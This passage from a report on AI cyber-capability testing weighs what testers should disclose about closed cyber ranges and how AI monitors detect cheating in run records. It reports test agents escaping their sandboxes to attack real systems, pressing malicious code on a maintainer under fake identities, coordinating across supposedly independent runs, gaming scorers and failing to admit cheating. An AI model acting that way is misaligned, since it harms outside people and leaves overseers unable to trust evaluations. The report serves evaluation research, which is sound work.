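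All these figures come from short puzzles. Contamination would look different on a range, because an agent can't recall a whole network takeover as a single string of text. An agent that had seen a published walkthrough would know which machines matter and which trails are false, so it would skip the exploration that makes a range harder than a puzzle. This would probably inflate range scores considerably, but nobody appears to have measured by how much.

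Keeping the test private is only a partial remedy. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, sort contamination by the route the information takes and argue that a private test blocks only the first of five:

- The test itself appears in the training data.
- The documents behind the test appear there, such as the public security advisories from which a designer built the scenario.
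- The outcome became known after the designer wrote the task but before the developer trained the model.
- The test is new but follows a pattern that the model has seen many times.
- The agent finds the answer during the run.

The second and fourth routes are hard to avoid on a realistic range, because real companies run familiar software with familiar mistakes. Not all such knowledge is contamination, since human attackers read security advisories too, and a model that applies one correctly has shown a relevant skill. Prior knowledge becomes a problem if the main claim is that the model can work out unfamiliar attacks by itself.

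The fifth route is a matter of security, and hiding the answers offers limited protection against agents meant to break into computers. In July 2026, models under test escaped their test environment and attacked outside systems. Angulo and colleagues report that accounts of the incident conflict. In its first disclosure, OpenAI said the breach reached an answer key, while independent investigators found that the attack had targeted the scorer. In another case, CAISI's agents came across a Cybench answer in a configuration file inside the test environment, so they did not need to escape it.

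Designers can make some secrets unnecessary. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) is a public benchmark of 898 tasks based on real vulnerabilities. The software generates the flags, so there is no fixed answer to memorise. A second AI agent then reads the run record and rejects successes that came from another vulnerability or a known public exploit. Liu and colleagues' open range includes cases with no public exploit material, although that advantage will fade as people post solutions.

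Secrecy can also be temporary. *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (2026), a survey of AI hacking agents, reports that the security company XBOW commissioned original puzzles and kept them confidential until it released the benchmark. Live contests supply new puzzles all year, but a realistic network takes much longer to build, so range owners cannot replace one every few weeks. They can keep the current scenario private and publish it when they retire it. Losing a good range too early is also becoming more harmful. In *The AI Security Landscape* (2026), Chris Meserole, who directs the Frontier Model Forum, a body that AI companies support, told a US congressional subcommittee that models now score so highly on many public cyber benchmarks that the results are of little use for measuring further progress.

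### The case for publication

The history of a flaw called Aurora shows how little of a sensitive file may need protection. In March 2007, hackers working for the US government demonstrated the flaw, which can damage electrical generators, at Idaho National Laboratory. ASIS International's *Slow Going in Utility Cybersecurity* (2009) records that a video leaked later that year, while the government kept the flaw's exact nature restricted. SecurityWeek's *DHS Mistakenly Releases 840-pages of Critical Infrastructure Documents Via Mishandled FOIA Request* describes how the Department of Homeland Security released the Aurora files by mistake in July 2014, after someone requested records about an unrelated attack on Google with the same name.

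Joe Weiss, an engineer who was working on repairs for Aurora, said in The Fiscal Times' *U.S. Power Grid Imperiled by DHS Data Dump* (2015) that the vast majority of the 800 or so pages were of no consequence, but that three slides amounted to a "hit list". They named electrical substations that an attacker could use to destroy parts of the grid, and large pumping stations in California. By his account, DHS had little reason to withhold anything but those three slides.

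The department defended the release on the grounds that the information was old and industry had dealt with the problem. Control Global's *Google Aurora vs ICS Aurora* (2014) disputes this and counts only two utilities that had responded. The project's original leader, writing in Langner's *Aurora revisited by its original project lead* (2014), could not tell whether the release was deliberate and noted that some people would think it overdue and others a grave mistake. If Control Global's count was right, the hazard had shrunk very little in seven years. Old scenarios lose their sensitivity on office networks because owners update software regularly. Industrial equipment can stay in place for decades, so tying the release of details to the repair works better than setting a fixed date.

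Restricting details can also slow repairs. NERC (2010), which sets reliability standards for the North American power grid, first notified the industry of Aurora in June 2007. More than three years later, it was issuing recommendations for plant owners to develop and test, and the supporting technical library was still restricted. The engineering was difficult, so the restriction may not have caused the delay. But ASIS International found that people in both government and industry had doubts about how quickly they were sharing such warnings.

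Officials make the opposite mistake when they treat one sensitive passage as a reason to hide a whole document. The National Academy of Sciences wrote a report in 2007 on weaknesses in the US power grid and intended to publish it, but Homeland Security classified all of it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Academy Report on Electric Grid Withheld for Five Years* describes the authors' objections, and a related Federation account quotes the Academy's statement that the department never supplied the guidance behind its decision. The report came out in 2012 with only several pages missing. A page-by-page review in 2007 could have given the public almost everything it got five years later.

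Releasing results without review can be just as careless. The DOE Inspector General (2015), the US energy department's internal watchdog, examined the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission's simulations of substation failures. Commission officials shared some or all of the results with industry and other parts of government without first asking whether the results contained classified information, although some staff thought the work mattered to national security.

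Researchers have long published work on water plants without exposing a real utility. *Attack Pattern Mining to Discover Hidden Threats to Industrial Control Systems* (2025) describes generating more than 100,000 attack patterns from data on SWaT, a small working treatment plant used for experiments. In *Baiting AI* (2026), Pasikhani, Gope and colleagues trained AI attackers to wear out a water plant's equipment while avoiding detection, and published their datasets and documentation.

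These examples weaken the case for hiding the layout of PNNL's model, which also represents a type of plant. They do less to support releasing a full record of a successful attack. Earlier researchers designed attacks on SWaT by hand, and some had no effect because the treatment process was so complex. A record of what worked would save an attacker much of that trial and error.

#### Poor tests and late warnings

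Secrecy hides a test's faults from outsiders. While preparing their experiment, Lee and colleagues found faults in 26 of the 210 puzzles in the public collection, including missing files and incomplete materials. Even a capable agent may fail such a puzzle. They could find and repair these faults because they had the puzzles. On a closed range, the same faults would lower the score without outsiders knowing.

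A more serious case became public in July 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had reviewed 141,006 runs and found three incidents, the earliest in April, in which Claude reached the open internet from a contractor's test environment and compromised real systems. Claude was told in its prompts that it had no internet access, but the contractor, Irregular, had misconfigured the environment. Once the contractor has closed such a gap, describing it barely helps attackers, but anyone relying on other results from the same environment needs to know about it.

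Publishing overall scores is even easier to defend. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives the approximate size of its best-known range (about 20 machines on four subnetworks), the number of runs, the token cap and the average progress of each model, without releasing the range. It also reports that a full-length run cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, an estimated $46 with the Chinese model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. These figures could help a criminal choose a model, but only slightly, because the models are on sale or free to download and the criminal can compare them directly.

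The same figures are more useful to defenders. AISI found that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and strip of safeguards, were 4 to 7 months behind the leading closed models on its cyber tests, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. Defenders have roughly that long to prepare after an ability appears in closed models, whose use companies can monitor, before it reaches open-weight models, which nobody can withdraw. If an agency withholds a score for six months, defenders may learn of the ability only after it has become freely available. PNNL ran its simulation in summer 2025 and announced it in January 2026, by which time Claude Sonnet 4 was no longer among Anthropic's leading models.

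Late warnings would hurt small water companies most. Meserole told the subcommittee that small, poorly funded operators in sectors such as water and healthcare are especially exposed, and that policymakers had been fairly unaware of where AI hacking ability was heading. He also asked for clear rules on when information that companies volunteer to the government could be made public. Such rules matter because an owner who expects a plant's weaknesses to be made public will not lend the plans for a replica. Agreeing before the test begins on what can be published would help.

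### A judgement on each part

The table gives a default for each part. A tester should depart from that default in unusual cases, such as when a score would identify a real site.

| Part | Who gains from disclosure | How long the hazard lasts | What outsiders lose if it stays secret | Default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layout copied from a real network | Intruders interested in that network | Until the owner substantially rebuilds the network | Reproduction and comparison with the real network | Withhold, but publish the type and approximate size |
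| Unpatched vulnerabilities | Attackers on every site with the product, and owners who can protect themselves | Until most sites have installed a fix | Reproduction and part of an audit | Tell the vendor and affected owners at once, and the public after the repair |
| Working attack code | Less skilled attackers, and defenders testing a repair | While exposed systems remain in use | Reproduction and part of an audit | Withhold, unless equivalent code is already public |
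| Run records | Attackers, developers of offensive agents, and evaluators looking for faults | While the techniques work, and longer as training data | An audit | Withhold the full record, but publish harmless extracts |
| Prompts and tools that raise performance | Attackers with weaker models, rival contractors and other testers | Until ordinary models do as well without them | Reproduction and close replication, and part of an audit | Describe what they do, and release those that add little |
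| Solutions and scoring keys | Developers seeking higher scores, and agents with web access | Until the scenario retires | An independent recount, and reproduction | Withhold until retirement, but publish the scoring rule |
| Capability thresholds | Developers aiming for one side of the line, and outsiders checking that the safeguards apply | While the threshold is in force | Any way to tell whether a result should trigger safeguards | Publish the threshold in words, but keep the scenario private |
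| Overall scores, run counts and known defects | Mainly defenders, customers and policymakers | Very short, if the score identifies no real site | A definite claim for any of the four checks to test | Publish |

Run records are the hardest details to decide on, because auditors need the same file that an attacker would most want. But some steps in a record are riskier to publish than others. When Claude chose another way past User Account Control, it used a known technique on a common operating system, and Anthropic has already described the step. Publishing the record of that step would add little risk and would let readers see how much the harness helped. The record of a step that exploited an unpatched controller would need to stay secret.

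Under these defaults, PNNL and Anthropic could publish the number of runs, how many reached the goal, how often a person stepped in, and exactly what took three hours. They could also describe the network's size as AISI does.

Whether to release ALOHA itself is harder to decide. A tool that rebuilds attacks from a written description would help a criminal as readily as it would help a small water company test its defences. But Caldera is already public and newer models are more capable than the one in the experiment, so ALOHA may now add very little. PNNL could find out by giving a current model the same attack description with and without ALOHA. A small difference would favour release, while a large one would be a good reason to limit the tool to defenders PNNL has vetted.

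## Reporting results from a range that stays closed

A tester who has decided what to withhold still has to write a report that readers can use. AISI has published such reports on three closed ranges, and they show how much a tester can tell the public without releasing the range. Readers have to take the tester's word for some things, such as a setup error in the newest range that outsiders could not have found.

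### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

The Last Ones is AISI's best-known range, the 32-step attack on a network of about 20 machines. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, the agent starts without any passwords and has to find vulnerabilities, steal login details, move from machine to machine and reach a protected database. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours for the whole attack. That figure doesn't come from a timed attempt, so it is only a rough guide to difficulty.

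Cooling Tower is AISI's range for industrial control systems. Claude Mythos Preview at first got stuck there among the ordinary office computers. Both ranges had a cap of 100 million tokens per run.

| Range | Model | Complete successes |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10, later given as 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
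| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, first version | None |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |

The newer version of Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete Cooling Tower. AISI concluded that a later version of the same model can change an estimate of what AI can do, even if the company has not announced a new model. If a report gives only the product name, readers can't tell that a result came from a newer version.

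The two figures for GPT-5.5 are harder to interpret. The Decoder reported 2 of 10, and AISI later reported 3 of 10. New runs, a scoring correction or a newer version of the model could each explain the change. The difference is small, but a tester who revises a published count should briefly say why.

Because AISI counts steps, the failed runs are informative too. Claude Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps over its ten attempts in April, or about 220 steps in total. The three complete runs account for 96 of those, so the seven failed runs averaged about 18 steps each. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 and never finished. A typical failed run by the stronger model therefore got only slightly further than an average run by the weaker one. Even without revealing what the obstacle was, these figures suggest that something around the middle of the attack stopped most runs, and that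 Claude Mythos Preview occasionally got past it.

The number of runs also varied between models. AISI gave some older models 15 runs of up to 10 million tokens but only five of up to 100 million, and it marked the point on its chart where the number of runs drops. Without that mark, a reader might attribute a bend in the line to the extra tokens, when it could come from averaging fewer runs.

Ghanem had listed defensive tools as part of AISI's approach to range design in February 2025, but these two ranges still lacked many of them. In April 2026, AISI warned that undefended ranges would soon be so easy that they could not distinguish between the best models. It planned new ranges with active monitoring, software to detect attacks on each machine, and real-time response to intrusions.

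### Zero Energy

AISI published results from a harder range on 1 December 2026, in a blog post and a technical report by its Cyber and Autonomous Systems team, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). The range, Zero Energy, simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Unlike AISI's earlier ranges, it has no planted weak route. The designers tried to make the network secure by working out the likely threats and having the design reviewed.

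Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the range took five months to design, build and secure. SpecterOps helped build it. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's technical authority on cyber security, helped review its security architecture.

Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, describes the network and the task. The company's computers belong to three separate "forests" in Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing accounts and permissions. Each forest has its own administrators, so an intruder who takes over one does not automatically control the others. The defences included:

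- single sign-on
- a dedicated workstation for administrators
- signed or encrypted internal traffic
- endpoint protection, which is software that watches each machine for malicious activity

The agent started on a machine that had common attack tools and could reach the network, but the agent had no account there. AISI told it only its goal, which was to recover the password hash of the main administrator account in the company's research section. A password hash is a scrambled form of a password. Windows often accepts this type of hash in place of the password, so an intruder with the administrator's hash can take control of that section's Windows systems.

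GPT-6.2 Astra reached the goal in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of the runs that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol, which EconoTimes calls the control model, failed every time. A control is useful here because readers would suspect that the range was easy if an older model had also succeeded every time. But a score of zero should be reported with the number of attempts. A model that succeeds 20% of the time would fail three runs in a row about half the time, and 12 in a row only about 7% of the time.

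Two models that both succeed every time can still be compared on speed and cost. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168. GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The "five hours" in Constantin's headline comes from a single GPT-6.2 Astra run that took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. That figure is correct, but only the median, which is almost three times as long, describes what the model usually does.

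AISI also reported that the models formed hypotheses about the hardened services, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools, behaviour it had not seen on its earlier ranges. This is arguably a more important finding than the success rate, because it suggests that the models can find new routes as well as follow known ones. It is also harder to check, since outsiders would need the run records to judge how new the methods were.

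According to Constantin, AISI said the results support OpenAI's view that both models meet the company's "Critical" threshold for cyber capability. AISI expects to test other companies' leading models in future. Until it does, the results cannot show whether OpenAI's models are ahead of the rest.

#### Which way the limits push

Besides the disabled safeguards, Zorz sets out several limits that AISI acknowledged, and they do not all push the result in the same direction.

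Some conditions made the range easier to attack than a well-defended network. Endpoint protection ran automatically, but no person or AI system responded to its alarms. When AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra in November, the software was missing security updates from September 2026 onwards. AISI had also turned off a group of Windows protections that did not work well on its simulated machines. One of them, Credential Guard, makes it harder to steal password hashes from a computer's memory. It would not have protected the main account database, but it might have blocked some of the steps leading to it.

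Other limits could make the range either easier or harder to attack than a real network. The range had no real users, so an agent could not trick an employee into giving up a password. It had no neglected old systems, which often give real intruders a way in but can also distract them from the best route. It had no cloud services either, and AISI accepts that "a fully on-premises network is unusual today".

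A third group of limits probably lowered the score. AISI noted that a better harness, a larger budget or a human guiding the agent could improve the results. Two models already succeeded every time, so any improvement would have to be faster or cheaper runs, or success on a harder network.

### The router error

AISI intended the agent to break into one of the company's external machines first and attack the internal network from there. A misconfigured router in the range let the agent skip that stage. Zorz quotes AISI as saying that the agent could "spoof connections originating from within the range", which means it could make traffic from its own machine appear to come from inside. This let it reach protected services directly, as well as the domain controllers, the servers that check passwords and hold the network's accounts.

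Getting past the router did not give the agent the administrator's password hash, so the successful runs are still good evidence that the models can defeat hardened internal services. The error makes them much weaker evidence that the models can break through the outer layer of such a network. How much weaker depends on how many of the 23 successful runs used the shortcut.

The router error arguably matters little if it was in the simulated company's own defences, because real companies misconfigure routers too and AISI wanted to know whether models could find a route that nobody had planted. It matters more if it was in the equipment that connected the agent to the company, which a real attacker would never meet. AISI took the more cautious reading and treated the error as an unintended advantage. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures offer some reassurance, because if the router had the same fault during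 its runs, the shortcut alone was not enough to make the range easy.

The NCSC's involvement did not prevent the error. An architecture review examines the plan for a network, and engineers can still make mistakes when they build it. A statement that a respected agency reviewed the design is therefore good evidence that the plan was sensible, but weak evidence that the finished range worked as planned. The NCSC's public response, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), argues that progress in AI changes the risks for all organisations. It advises on what to do if the result is right, so it does not serve as a second check.

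Outsiders know about the router only because AISI told them. Lee and colleagues could find the faulty puzzles in a public collection, but nobody outside AISI and its partners could inspect Zero Energy's router. If AISI hadn't mentioned it, readers couldn't have distinguished its report from one on a range with no faults.

AISI also had a reason to say nothing about the error, since it weakens AISI's most striking result. Because AISI disclosed it anyway, readers have good reason to trust the rest of the report more. The disclosure does not show that AISI found every fault, or that other testers were as careful or candid.

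Where a caveat appears in a report also matters, because many readers will see only the abstract or a news story based on it. In the technical report's abstract, AISI says that it disabled the safeguards but leaves out the router error. A fuller headline claim would fit in two sentences: "With its safeguards disabled and nobody responding to alarms, GPT-6.2 Astra took over a hardened test network in 12 of 12 runs. A router error gave it more access at the start than we intended."

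### What outsiders can check

A checker needs seven items, and AISI's Zero Energy report supplies some of them. AISI has published the goal, which is also the scoring rule, and has described the scenario and the agent's starting machine. There is also a public explanation for the one unfinished run. AISI has not released the range or the full run records, and outsiders cannot get the same pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra.

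Outsiders can therefore audit the results only in part. The scoring needs little judgement, since a password hash is either right or wrong, but outsiders cannot see how the agents obtained it. They can check whether the published figures are consistent. Constantin reports that AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November. Twelve runs with a median of 15.4 hours would not fit into four days one after another, so AISI must have run several at once, presumably on separate copies of the range. The run records could show whether every copy had the same router error.

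Outsiders can't reproduce the result, but AISI could repair the router and run the test again, which would add more to the evidence than any other single step. At the median cost, another 12 runs of GPT-6.2 Astra would come to about $2,000 in model use, which is very little compared with five months of building work. If the model still succeeded almost every time, the router error would no longer matter much. If its success rate fell sharply, AISI would need to revise its main conclusion about hardened networks.

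Replication is more practical. Another laboratory knows enough to build a Windows network with three forests, similar defences, the same starting position and the same goal. It would not be a close copy, so a different success rate could reflect the network as much as the model. The work would also be expensive if it took close to five months. SpecterOps advertises dozens of ready-made scenarios and builds custom ones, which could shorten the job, but a second range from the same builder might have the same gaps as the first. An AI company could also buy similar ranges to train its models, and Zero Energy might then resemble a model's training more closely than AISI intended.

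AISI has not compared Zero Energy with a real network, and readers cannot estimate from its list of differences how the success rate would change on one. The list does help them avoid the worst misreading, that the models would succeed every time against a real company with a security team on duty.

AISI could eventually allow fuller checks by releasing the range. Zero Energy does not copy a real site, so its layout would not expose anyone's network. The main reasons to keep it closed are contamination and the possibility that the run records contain attack methods that still work. Contamination will matter less as more models solve the range. Constantin quotes Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, as writing that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer". The range can still measure weaker models, including those that anyone can download, so AISI has a reason to wait. It could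 set a release condition now, such as the date on which it stops using the range for new tests.

### A minimum report for a closed range

AISI's reports are a good base for a minimum standard, with a few additions to cover their gaps. A tester can usually publish every item below without releasing the range. It may have to leave out details that would identify a real site or that a contract protects, and it should say when it has done so.

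1. **Who built, ran, reviewed and paid for the test.** Readers need to know who might gain from a high or low score. The tester should also say whether reviewers saw only the design or the finished range, and whether the model's developer has bought ranges from the same builder.

2. **The type and approximate size of the network.** "About 20 machines on four subnetworks" tells readers much more than "a corporate network", and it gives another laboratory something to build from.

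3. **The starting access, the goal and any hints.** An agent that starts with a password has an easier task than one without, and reaching one database is a smaller achievement than taking over every machine.

4. **Planted weaknesses and defences.** Finding a route that a designer left on purpose is different from finding one that nobody knew about. The tester should list any normal protection that was switched off, even if the reason was purely technical, because readers will otherwise assume that it was on.

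5. **The exact model version, the test dates and the state of the safeguards.** One product name can cover versions of very different ability, and the public may not have access to the one that the tester used.

6. **The harness, the tools and any human help.** Readers need these to judge how much of the result is the model's own work. If a person restarted the agent or corrected it, the result no longer shows what the agent can do alone.

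7. **The limits on tokens and time, and the median amount used.** Readers cannot interpret a failure without the limits, and the median stops one unusually fast run from standing for all of them.

8. **Every run that began.** The tester should give the numbers of successes, failures and discarded runs for each model, including the models that never succeeded. It should decide the rules for discarding runs before the test, because otherwise it could drop failures and call them technical faults.

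9. **The rule for success, and who or what applied it.** A rule that a program can check, such as a match with a stored password hash, leaves less room for error than a person's opinion of the log.

10. **Progress in the failed runs.** The average number of steps, with the lowest and highest, shows whether a model nearly finished or never got started. If most runs stopped in the same section, the tester should name the type of section, as AISI did for Cooling Tower.

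11. **Known faults and the search for them.** For each fault, the tester should say how many runs it affected and whether a repeat without it gave the same result. If the tester found none, it should say so and explain how it looked, including how many run records people read. Silence could mean that the range was sound or that nobody checked.

12. **The likely effect of each limit.** A list of ten caveats leaves most readers unsure whether the true figure is higher or lower. The tester knows the range and is in the best position to say, for example, that missing defenders probably raised the score and a simple harness probably lowered it.

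13. **What is missing from the report, and why.** The tester should name the rule or contract behind each omission and the date or event that ends it, so that readers know whom to ask and when. It should also say whether the AI company could change the text or stop its publication.

14. **Corrections to earlier results.** If a count changes from 2 of 10 to 3 of 10, readers need to know whether the model improved or the tester fixed a mistake. A dated note at the top of the original report is enough.

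## Finding faults that only the run records show

A tester can count every success correctly and still publish a misleading score. On Zero Energy, an agent succeeds when it submits the right password hash. The hash matches whether the agent broke through the defences, found a copy an engineer left behind, or took it from the computer running the test. Usually, only the run record shows which of these happened.

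Records can also show that a score is too low. AISI analysed 6,390 records from its tests of AI agents and found refusals and faulty tool use. A model that refuses a task, or whose tools break, scores zero, just like a model that lacks the skill. AISI warns in *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* that average pass rates, used alone, can hide these differences.

Outsiders can sometimes read the run records themselves. The SWE-bench project, which tests models on repairing real software, hosts the logs behind its leaderboard. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* reports that after users discovered agents could look ahead in a project's version history, members of the public reviewed the logs to assess how far the loophole had affected the leaderboard. On a closed range, only the tester and those it admits can review the logs.

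### AISI's study of cheating

In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published on 21 July 2026, AISI reported how often models try to cheat on its hacking tests. AISI defines cheating as taking an unintended shortcut to a goal through an action that is outside the task's scope or that the rules explicitly forbid. The definition does not depend on intent, so a model can cheat through a misunderstanding.

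AISI used another AI model as a monitor. The monitor read all the reasoning and actions in each run, then labelled both the run as a whole and the individual actions. AISI revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms. AISI also tested it on examples of cheating that people had found by hand, to estimate how many cases it missed.

All five models tried to cheat, although no prompt encouraged them to. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, GPT-5.4 did so in 67 of 475 runs (14.1%), GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6% of runs, GPT-5.5 in 11.4%, Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1% and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that each model had 475 runs. With that many runs, chance probably doesn't explain the gap between the highest and lowest rates, but the rates for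 the three OpenAI models are too close to rank. AISI found no clear link between a model's capability and how often it tried to cheat.

The models searched the internet for solutions, attacked systems that were not the target, and probed the testing software for answers. When AISI accidentally made one task impossible to solve, the model ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's testing systems, which set off a security alert.

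AISI treats its figures as lower bounds because the monitor may have missed some attempts. If the monitor caught four in five, for example, GPT-5.4's true rate would be about 18%. The figures are lower bounds only if few false alarms remain, since each one pushes the figure up.

These percentages do not measure how much cheating raised scores. An attempt to cheat can fail, and the agent may then solve the task properly. AISI states that its staff manually review the records behind all its published capability results and that, to the best of their knowledge, no model has cheated successfully in them. If that is right, cheating had no effect on the published scores, and subtracting 14 percentage points from GPT-5.4's result would be a mistake. But reviewers can only correct for the cheating they recognise. AISI also notes that cheating significantly affected an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol by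 METR, an independent group that tests AI models.

AISI found that asking models whether they had cheated was unreliable. Models did not consistently acknowledge what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. A model's written reasoning is not enough either. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.7 produced no reasoning in 87% of cheating cases, and that GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning contained no sign of the forbidden action in 40%. A tester who releases an agent's account of a run but withholds the commands therefore gives a checker very little evidence. Even the tester may have an incomplete record. AISI, for example, lacked full access to the reasoning of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5.

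### CAISI's search of its own logs

CAISI, AISI's American counterpart, had published a similar search eight months earlier. In their write-up, Hamin and Edelman say a model cheats if it exploits a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the evaluators built it, and solves the task in a way that makes the result invalid. Under this definition, an action can be cheating even if no rule forbids it. This mattered because CAISI had not told models that they couldn't look up answers to the public Cybench puzzles.

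CAISI had too many logs for people to read them all. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* explains how three AI models reviewed each one. The reviewers received:

- the log itself
- the score the run had received
- information about the intended solution
- a list of known types of cheating, with examples of what to flag and what to ignore

Each reviewer gave a confidence score from 1 to 10, a justification, and the numbers of the messages a person should review. CAISI kept the detections with an average confidence of at least 5, and people then checked every reported case of successful cheating.

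CAISI began with reviewers that flagged too much, because people can throw out false alarms but never see the cases that a reviewer misses. It also found that the reviewers became much more reliable once they had the intended solution. Puzzle designers hide flags in so many ways that a legitimate solution can look suspicious. This is a problem for closed ranges, because an outsider who receives the logs without the solution will make more mistakes, and the solution is one of the things the range's owner most wants to keep private.

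CAISI separates contamination during the test from grader gaming, in which a model satisfies the automatic scorer without doing the intended task.

| Test | What the model did | Kind of cheating | Cases | Share of logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking puzzles) | Found the answer online | Contamination | 4 | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | Looked up a later version of the code | Contamination | 2 | 0.1% |
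| SWE-bench Verified | Passed the tests without properly fixing the fault | Grader gaming | 5 | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench (known vulnerabilities), CAISI's private version | Crashed the server without using the intended vulnerability | Grader gaming | Found in at least five models | 4.8% |

The highest rate came from the test that outsiders could not inspect. Keeping tasks private helps prevent contamination, but it does not stop a scorer from accepting the wrong evidence. On one CVE-Bench task, the model had to make a server stop responding by exploiting a particular flaw. GPT-4o instead overwhelmed the server with random data, and the scorer gave it the point. Several models found loopholes in the same few tasks, a concentration that the 4.8% average does not show. A pass on those tasks was therefore weak evidence of the skill CAISI wanted to measure.

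CAISI also found many failed attempts. All 14 models in one comparison tried to guess the flag on at least one Cybench puzzle, and none ever guessed correctly. The British and American figures differ so much in large part because AISI's 14.1% counts runs with an attempt, while CAISI's 0.3% counts runs that succeeded through cheating. CAISI's figures are also lower bounds, and they cannot be used to rank the models because the old logs came from different sets of models with different numbers of attempts.

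### The incident of July 2026

Four days after AISI published its study, it began a routine test in which agents went much further out of bounds. The test, described in AISI's *Incident Report* of 4 August, compared a new cyber range with an existing one. AISI ran seven models a total of 122 times, with the AI companies' cyber safeguards switched off, and gave the agents internet access so they could download tools.

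AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions in which agents targeted real people and organisations on the live internet, spread across 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press for its approval. A human maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of resulting real-world harm.

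The overall rate of 8% does not describe individual models well. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of Claude Mythos 5's 43 runs were affected, or 21%. For GPT-5.6 Sol, one run in 35 was affected, or about 3%.

#### How AISI discovered it

On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security team noticed data leaving a test system through a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. The evaluation team began reading the agent's activity within minutes, and AISI stopped every run within an hour of the alert. But the behaviour had started on 25 July. The alert came from general security monitoring, and AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the runs live. If the agent had used an ordinary connection, AISI might have learned of its actions only when somebody read the records or a victim complained.

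AISI then went through all 122 runs with automated scanning and expert reading, and found that it had misconfigured the prompt in a number of them. As a result, the agent in those runs wrongly believed that no solution existed within the scope of the task. The misconfiguration does not fully explain the behaviour, since some agents acted the same way with the correct instructions. It also affects the scores, because a failure under a misconfigured prompt is poor evidence that the model lacked the ability.

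AISI had also not specifically told the agents to leave outsiders alone, so a reviewer who looked only for breaches of written instructions could have missed some of the most serious actions.

Another fault appears only when someone reads several records together. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing accounts and material it had left behind. Later agents found and used them, so some runs that AISI had set up as separate attempts were no longer independent.

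#### What outsiders could assess

AISI published a technical report with the announcement. Out-Law, a legal news service, says it is 35 pages long and gives five factors that may have contributed to the agents' behaviour. The report also summarises all the cases. Outsiders can use it to judge whether AISI classified the actions sensibly, and to debate how far the models or the set-up were to blame. But they cannot use a list of 19 actions to check whether AISI missed any others, or to confirm that the other 112 runs contained none.

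A second reader of the run records can do more to find faults. Anthropic examined the nine affected runs of its own model and published its assessment on 23 October, the same day AISI (2026) published a follow-up investigation. Anthropic knows the model better than anyone else, but it has a commercial interest in how people judge the model. AISI said in August that it also intended to have METR do an independent review.

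A first search of run records can miss incidents. Anthropic found three in its own records, but later reported that its search of roughly 141,000 records had overlooked a set that also had internet access. It noticed the gap in August while preparing records for METR, an outside reviewer that had not yet begun its work, and then found a fourth incident, from January 2026. Anthropic widened the search to about 481 million records and used a filter to select 9.2 million of them for Claude to review. The review found no other case as severe as the four.

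Anthropic also changed its interpretation of the records. In July, it described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. After a fuller analysis, it concluded that the models had read the evidence selectively, in ways that justified continuing. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar finding from AISI's simulations of its own incident. Claude Mythos 5 frequently attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said attacking would harm real people. A model's stated belief is therefore weak evidence about why it acted, and honest readers of the same record may disagree about the reason.

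### A forbidden shortcut in one of ten runs

Such a discovery can change a score. In an invented example, a tester reports that a model finished a range in 3 of 10 attempts. A second reader finds that in one of the three successes the agent broke the rules by copying the answer from the scoring server.

| Treatment of the run | Count | Success rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success, as first reported | 3 of 10 | 30% | 7% to 65% |
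| Failure | 2 of 10 | 20% | 3% to 56% |
| Left out | 2 of 9 | 22% | 3% to 60% |

CAISI suggests that evaluators may discard the affected runs if cheating is rare, and have the scoring system mark them as failures if it is common. Counting them as failures is usually safer, because agents may be more likely to try a shortcut when they are stuck. Discarding those runs would then remove attempts that would otherwise have failed, which inflates the score.

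The intervals overlap so much that the correction should barely change anyone's view of the model's underlying success rate, but it removes a third of the successes in the headline claim. The correction matters more when a claim depends on a single successful run. If the count falls from 1 of 10 to 0 of 10, the interval moves only from about 0–45% to 0–31%, but the tester can no longer say that the model has ever finished the range.

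The second reader needs only the three successful records to check whether cheating inflated this score, but needs the seven failures to check whether broken tools, refusals or bad instructions lowered it. Both questions matter to someone deciding whether a model is dangerous, so a tester who can admit a reader for only a day should have them read the successes first and then a sample of the failures.

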